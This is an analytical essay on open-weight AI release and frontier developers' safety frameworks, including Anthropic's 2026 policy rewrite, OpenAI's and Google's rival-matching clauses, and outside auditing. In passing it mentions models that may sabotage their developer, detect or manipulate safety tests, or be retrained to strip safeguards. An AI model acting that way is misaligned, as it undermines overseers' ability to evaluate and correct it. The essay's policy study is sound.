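Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, two of the open-weight models Wallace and colleagues used for comparison, came out after SecureBio finished its tests, so the outside comparison was out of date before OpenAI published it.

New models don't weaken the claim that gpt-oss adds little to what is already available, because equally capable public models stay public and each stronger release makes gpt-oss matter less. But the claim that nobody can retrain gpt-oss to reach High capability gets weaker with time, because attackers will have better training methods, more data and better tools than OpenAI had in 2025. OpenAI can repeat the test every year, but it can't recall the model if the result is bad.

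Each new release needs a new comparison, but comparing it with rival models can mislead. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open-weight releases could push capabilities to dangerous levels even if no single release makes a big jump. If each of five successive models beat the best existing one by 3 to 5 points on a biology test, the total gain would be 15 to 25 points, although each developer could truthfully say that its own model added little. A fixed limit on a model's capabilities after hostile retraining would catch this gradual rise. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open-weight models could reach High if progress continues at a similar pace.

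### The case for releasing weights

Open release lets outsiders check a developer's claims. Hossain and colleagues could attack 21 models without asking permission, and O'Brien and colleagues published their own models so that others could study the effects of filtering. Casper and colleagues mention that the release of DeepSeek R1 allowed independent safety research on a model close to the best available. Closed models can hinder such work. O'Brien reports that Fable's safeguards have started to flag some tasks in a project on safer training methods.

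Open weights also spread power more widely. In June 2026 a government order led Anthropic to cut off every Fable 5 user within hours, and no company or government could do that to a model already on people's own computers. Moonshot argues that open-weight models help organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Researchers also say China's embrace of open-weight models is closing the AI capability gap between China and the United States, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

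Despite these benefits, open-weight models also enable harm. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Developers can't control copies that people have already downloaded, so they can't cut off users when a government orders them to, but they can't stop criminals either.

The case for release is strongest for models whose worst-case abilities fall well short of serious danger. Safety researchers could learn a great deal from such a model, and a mistake about its safeguards would matter less. If a model's abilities come close to serious danger, delaying its release by some months would hold back some research but give defenders time to prepare, and a mistaken release could not be undone.

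Casper and colleagues suggest opening access in stages, so that a developer can watch for problems while it can still withdraw the model. For example, the developer could let outsiders retrain the model on the developer's servers before publishing the weights. To learn much from this, it would have to allow retraining that it would normally block, since people who download the weights will face no such limits. Someone planning serious misuse would probably wait for the download, so a trial without incidents would be weak evidence about what the most dangerous users would do.

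## What companies promise in writing

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can promise very little about what people will do with them. It can still make promises about its own actions, for example that it won't release a model until certain safeguards are in place. A company controls its own releases, so it could guarantee this. The strength of that guarantee depends on how the company defines adequate safeguards, who judges whether they are in place, and how easily the company can change the promise.

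Many developers publish their promises in a safety framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve of these frameworks, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Their basic component is the capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model would pose severe risks unless the developer added new safeguards.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

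In September 2023 Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its safety and security measures would keep the risks below acceptable levels. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opens with this promise. Anthropic now says the promise applied regardless of whether other developers did the same.

The first version of Anthropic's policy contained some exact rules, and the company broke a few of them. In October 2024 it admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and Anthropic hadn't designed the tests in one area to show the safety margin that the policy mentioned. It considered the risk from these lapses minimal.

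The new version allowed six months between rounds and replaced the fixed margin with informal estimates. Anthropic explained that the short deadline had led its teams to test often rather than well, and that nobody could yet calculate the margin with confidence. These are good reasons, but the change made the promise harder to check. Anyone who knows the dates can see that a test was three days late, while judging an informal estimate takes expertise and access to the company's data.

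In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its security standard for models that might help people make biological or chemical weapons. The standard had excluded only attacks by highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, but the new version excluded attacks by any sophisticated insider. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that a universal jailbreak was a more likely route to misuse. By February 2026 Anthropic found it increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and said that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy.

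### The 2026 rewrite

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in a version dated 8 July, separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks every leading developer should do. In shortened form, three of its four thresholds look like this:

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Models could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its current protections, including filters at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
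| Models with access to sensitive systems could plausibly commit sabotage | Report on the models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the level of risk | Make a strong argument that models won't carry out sabotage that substantially raises the odds of a later catastrophe |
| Models could automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Do ambitious security research, log and analyse all critical development work, test alignment, and publish reports that outsiders review | Make a strong argument that neither state-backed users nor malicious employees, including the chief executive, could use the models to cause a catastrophe |

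Anthropic's own plans mostly consist of work it can do and describe. Its recommendations are about the risk itself, and Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, points out that the old policy presented some of these recommendations as commitments Anthropic would keep on its own.

The company expects to meet the recommendations for the first two thresholds anyway, but says it can't give guarantees because attackers keep adapting and models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. For automated research, it says only that it expects to lead the industry in reducing risk.

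Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls public goals rather than "hard commitments". One goal, set in February 2026 with a deadline of January 2027, was to build a method of finding jailbreaks in its weapons filters that did at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met the goal in October, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run from April to September. The goal is fairly clear because it specifies a comparison, but Anthropic ran both the system and the bounties and judged the result itself.

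Anthropic's policy includes two promises to delay development. The first applies if Anthropic has built or is about to build a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. The second applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

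Neither promise applies if a careless rival is close behind. This is the most worrying case, and it may be a common one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The policy allows Anthropic to pause in other cases, and the company says it would strongly consider doing so.

### Reaching a threshold

The new policy had its first serious test in November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold for automated research. The company based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, and said its latest released model hadn't met the threshold.

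Anthropic meets the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also meets the threshold if the pace of progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automated research, and further acceleration is likely. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if computing power and better methods together normally produce a ninefold gain each year, a doubled pace would produce an 81-fold gain.

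According to Zinner, METR calculated from unpublished figures in Anthropic's August risk report that progress had reached 1.97 times the normal rate, which is a 76-fold gain on the same scale. No measurement of AI progress is accurate enough to separate 1.97 from 2, so a company in this position has to judge whether it has crossed the threshold. Anthropic had also changed the definition in July, so that the threshold would not be met if AI greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it down enough to keep overall progress constant. The company says the threshold has been hard to define in practice.

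Under the earlier policy, Anthropic would have had to stop unless it had adequate safeguards for a model at this level. Under the current policy, once a model meets the threshold, Anthropic must do the planned work and, if it withholds important information from a public risk report, undergo an outside review. It has to delay only in the two situations described above. In its filing, Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications.

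### Why Anthropic changed the promise

Anthropic describes a collective action problem. If one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company says this hasn't happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which a leading company that adopts a good practice attracts staff and customers, and rivals copy it. He writes that no one can reduce the risks to precisely zero, but that the right choices can make them very small.

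The critic thezvi agrees that other companies copy Anthropic, but argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company racing to stay ahead also makes its rivals race, which is a bad trade if even the best company's precautions are "woefully inadequate". Amodei acknowledges that his strategy works better for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

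On 30 November Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. It did so without waiting for other companies, and Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the decision. The delay is some evidence that a company can slow down alone, at least for a short time.

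*Same Song, New Ticker*, from the programmer's newsletter Tech Trenches, questions how outsiders could know that the pause happened, since none of them had seen the original date and Anthropic alone will decide when its safeguards are ready. It accepts that the company postponed something, because Anthropic's share prospectus mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk. In June, the newsletter had objected to an earlier Anthropic pledge to slow down if every rival did the same, calling it "a pledge that never has to be kept". The objection also applies to the promise to delay when every competitor has strong safeguards, since one careless competitor is enough to cancel it.

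### Similar clauses at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI added a similar rule to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks.

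In that version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company said its most advanced models weren't yet capable enough to pose severe biological or cybersecurity risks, even without safeguards. That was no longer true by September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had said in August that it was rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). New monitoring for Astra added about 20% to its computing costs, and a rule that lets a company match a rival's weaker safeguards matters more when safeguards are this expensive.

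Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows the company to release a model with dangerous abilities if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. As part of its ordinary assessment, Google considers what other public models can do. If similarly capable models have few safeguards, it reasons, its own release probably adds little risk. Google can also accept weaker security than it recommends if that matches what others apply to similar models. It says its recommended security levels will be "of limited social utility" unless the whole field adopts them.

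Google considers rivals' safeguards when it assesses misuse, but not when it assesses the release of models that can speed up AI research. This makes sense because a better filter on one chatbot may only send someone who wants help with a cyberattack to another that is easier to fool, whereas a model that sabotages its own developer is just as dangerous even if another company's model might do the same.

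The companies also differ in who has to approve such reasoning. Anthropic requires explicit approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust if a comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. It must also say so if it considers the total risk high. Google leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis in the newsletter Frontier Risk, describes the latest version as an improvement overall but says it still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

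### Five developers and one disaster

If five developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a certain disaster, the chance that at least one of them causes it is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. The table shows how that figure changes depending on what the developers do.

| What the developers do | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|
| All five stay at 2% | 9.6% |
| One halves its risk to 1% | 8.7% |
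| One stops completely | 7.8% |
| One stops, and the risk at each of the other four rises to 2.5% | 9.6% |
| All five halve their risk to 1% | 4.9% |
| All five let their risk rise to 3% | 14.1% |

Supporters of judging models by marginal risk can argue that one developer has little effect on total risk. Halving its own risk lowers the total by less than one percentage point. If it stops and its customers and researchers move to less careful companies, the total may not fall at all. A rule that ignores this could make a company give up its influence without reducing the total. The argument is stronger for misuse, because an attacker who can choose among five models needs only one with weak safeguards.

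But a small reduction in the total can still save many lives. If the disaster would kill a million people, lowering its probability from 9.6% to 8.7% would save about 9,200 lives on average. The realist argument also depends heavily on how much the risk at other developers rises after a company stops. In the table, a rise from 2% to 2.5% at each of the other four is just enough to cancel the benefit, and with a smaller rise, stopping would reduce the total risk. Anthropic's policy gives no estimate of this effect, and the company that makes the judgement would lose money by stopping.

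Critics of marginal risk worry about what happens when every developer reasons this way. Each of the five can correctly say that halving its own risk would barely change the total, so none of them does it, and the total stays at 9.6% when it could be 4.9%. The same reasoning can justify weaker safeguards. If one developer lets its risk rise from 2% to 3%, the total goes up by about 0.9 points, which it might call insignificant. If a second and then a third do the same, each judging its increase against the latest total, the combined risk reaches 12.3%, although no single step added a full point.

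OpenAI's conditions slow this process but don't stop it. The company has to stay safer than the rival that released the dangerous system, but if that rival's risk is 10%, OpenAI could let its own rise from 2% to 9% and still comply. The more important condition is that overall risk must not meaningfully increase. OpenAI would need to measure the increase from a fixed starting point, such as the date it adopted the framework, because otherwise a series of small changes could each pass. Anthropic's duty to report high absolute risk protects better against the ratchet, since readers could see the total rising even while every company reported a small share, but it doesn't oblige anyone to reduce the total.

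### What outsiders check

A government or an independent auditor could hold all the companies to the same standard, but so far outsiders have mostly tested and commented. By April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute had tested over 30 models. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the institute's role is to build an evidence base, assess safeguards and suggest improvements (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Its director has told MPs that it is not certifying models. A developer can truthfully say that the institute tested its model, but the test doesn't amount to approval.

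The testing is also voluntary. Narayan defended that arrangement in August but didn't rule out a law, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). In September, the chair of Parliament's Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the institute's director that a meeting requested in July was still unconfirmed almost two months later.

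METR sees more of Anthropic's evidence than the public does. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from models in use in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic could remove non-public information from METR's reviews before publication. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that the cuts mattered. Readers get a valuable independent opinion, but they can't check the reasoning behind it.

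Anthropic's policy also provides for an outside review, about once a year, of whether the company has followed its own procedures. The review does not cover "substantive outcomes". Reviewers could confirm that Anthropic published its risk reports on time and that the trust approved the outside reviewers. Anthropic could pass even if its argument about a model's danger was wrong.

American states are starting to turn some of these voluntary practices into law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires published safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and gives large developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows only 72 hours for such reports. According to a November 2026 article in the trade publication The Paypers, it covers developers of the largest models with annual revenue above $500 million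 and caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million. That is less than 0.2% of any covered company's annual revenue.

Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also asks the companies that sign it for a framework that describes, at a high level, how they assess and reduce the most serious risks, according to METR (2025).

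Disclosure laws make false statements riskier and give outsiders something to compare with what a company does. Securities law already has a similar effect. Anthropic told investors in a filing that it had met its threshold for automated research, and Zinner found no separate announcement among the company's news or on its policy page. But a company that expects an audit has a reason to make vaguer promises, because an auditor can easily show that the company missed a three-month deadline but would struggle to show that an argument wasn't "strong". Legislators can reduce this problem by setting some requirements themselves, as New York did with its 72-hour deadline.

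Amodei wants Congress to go much further and require testing by government agencies or licensed organisations. He also wants it to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds unless safety and security improve to match. This would remove American companies' main excuse for matching a careless American rival, but developers elsewhere could carry on as before. If four of the five developers in the example had to halve their 2% risk and the fifth, in another country, did not, the total would fall from 9.6% to 5.9%.
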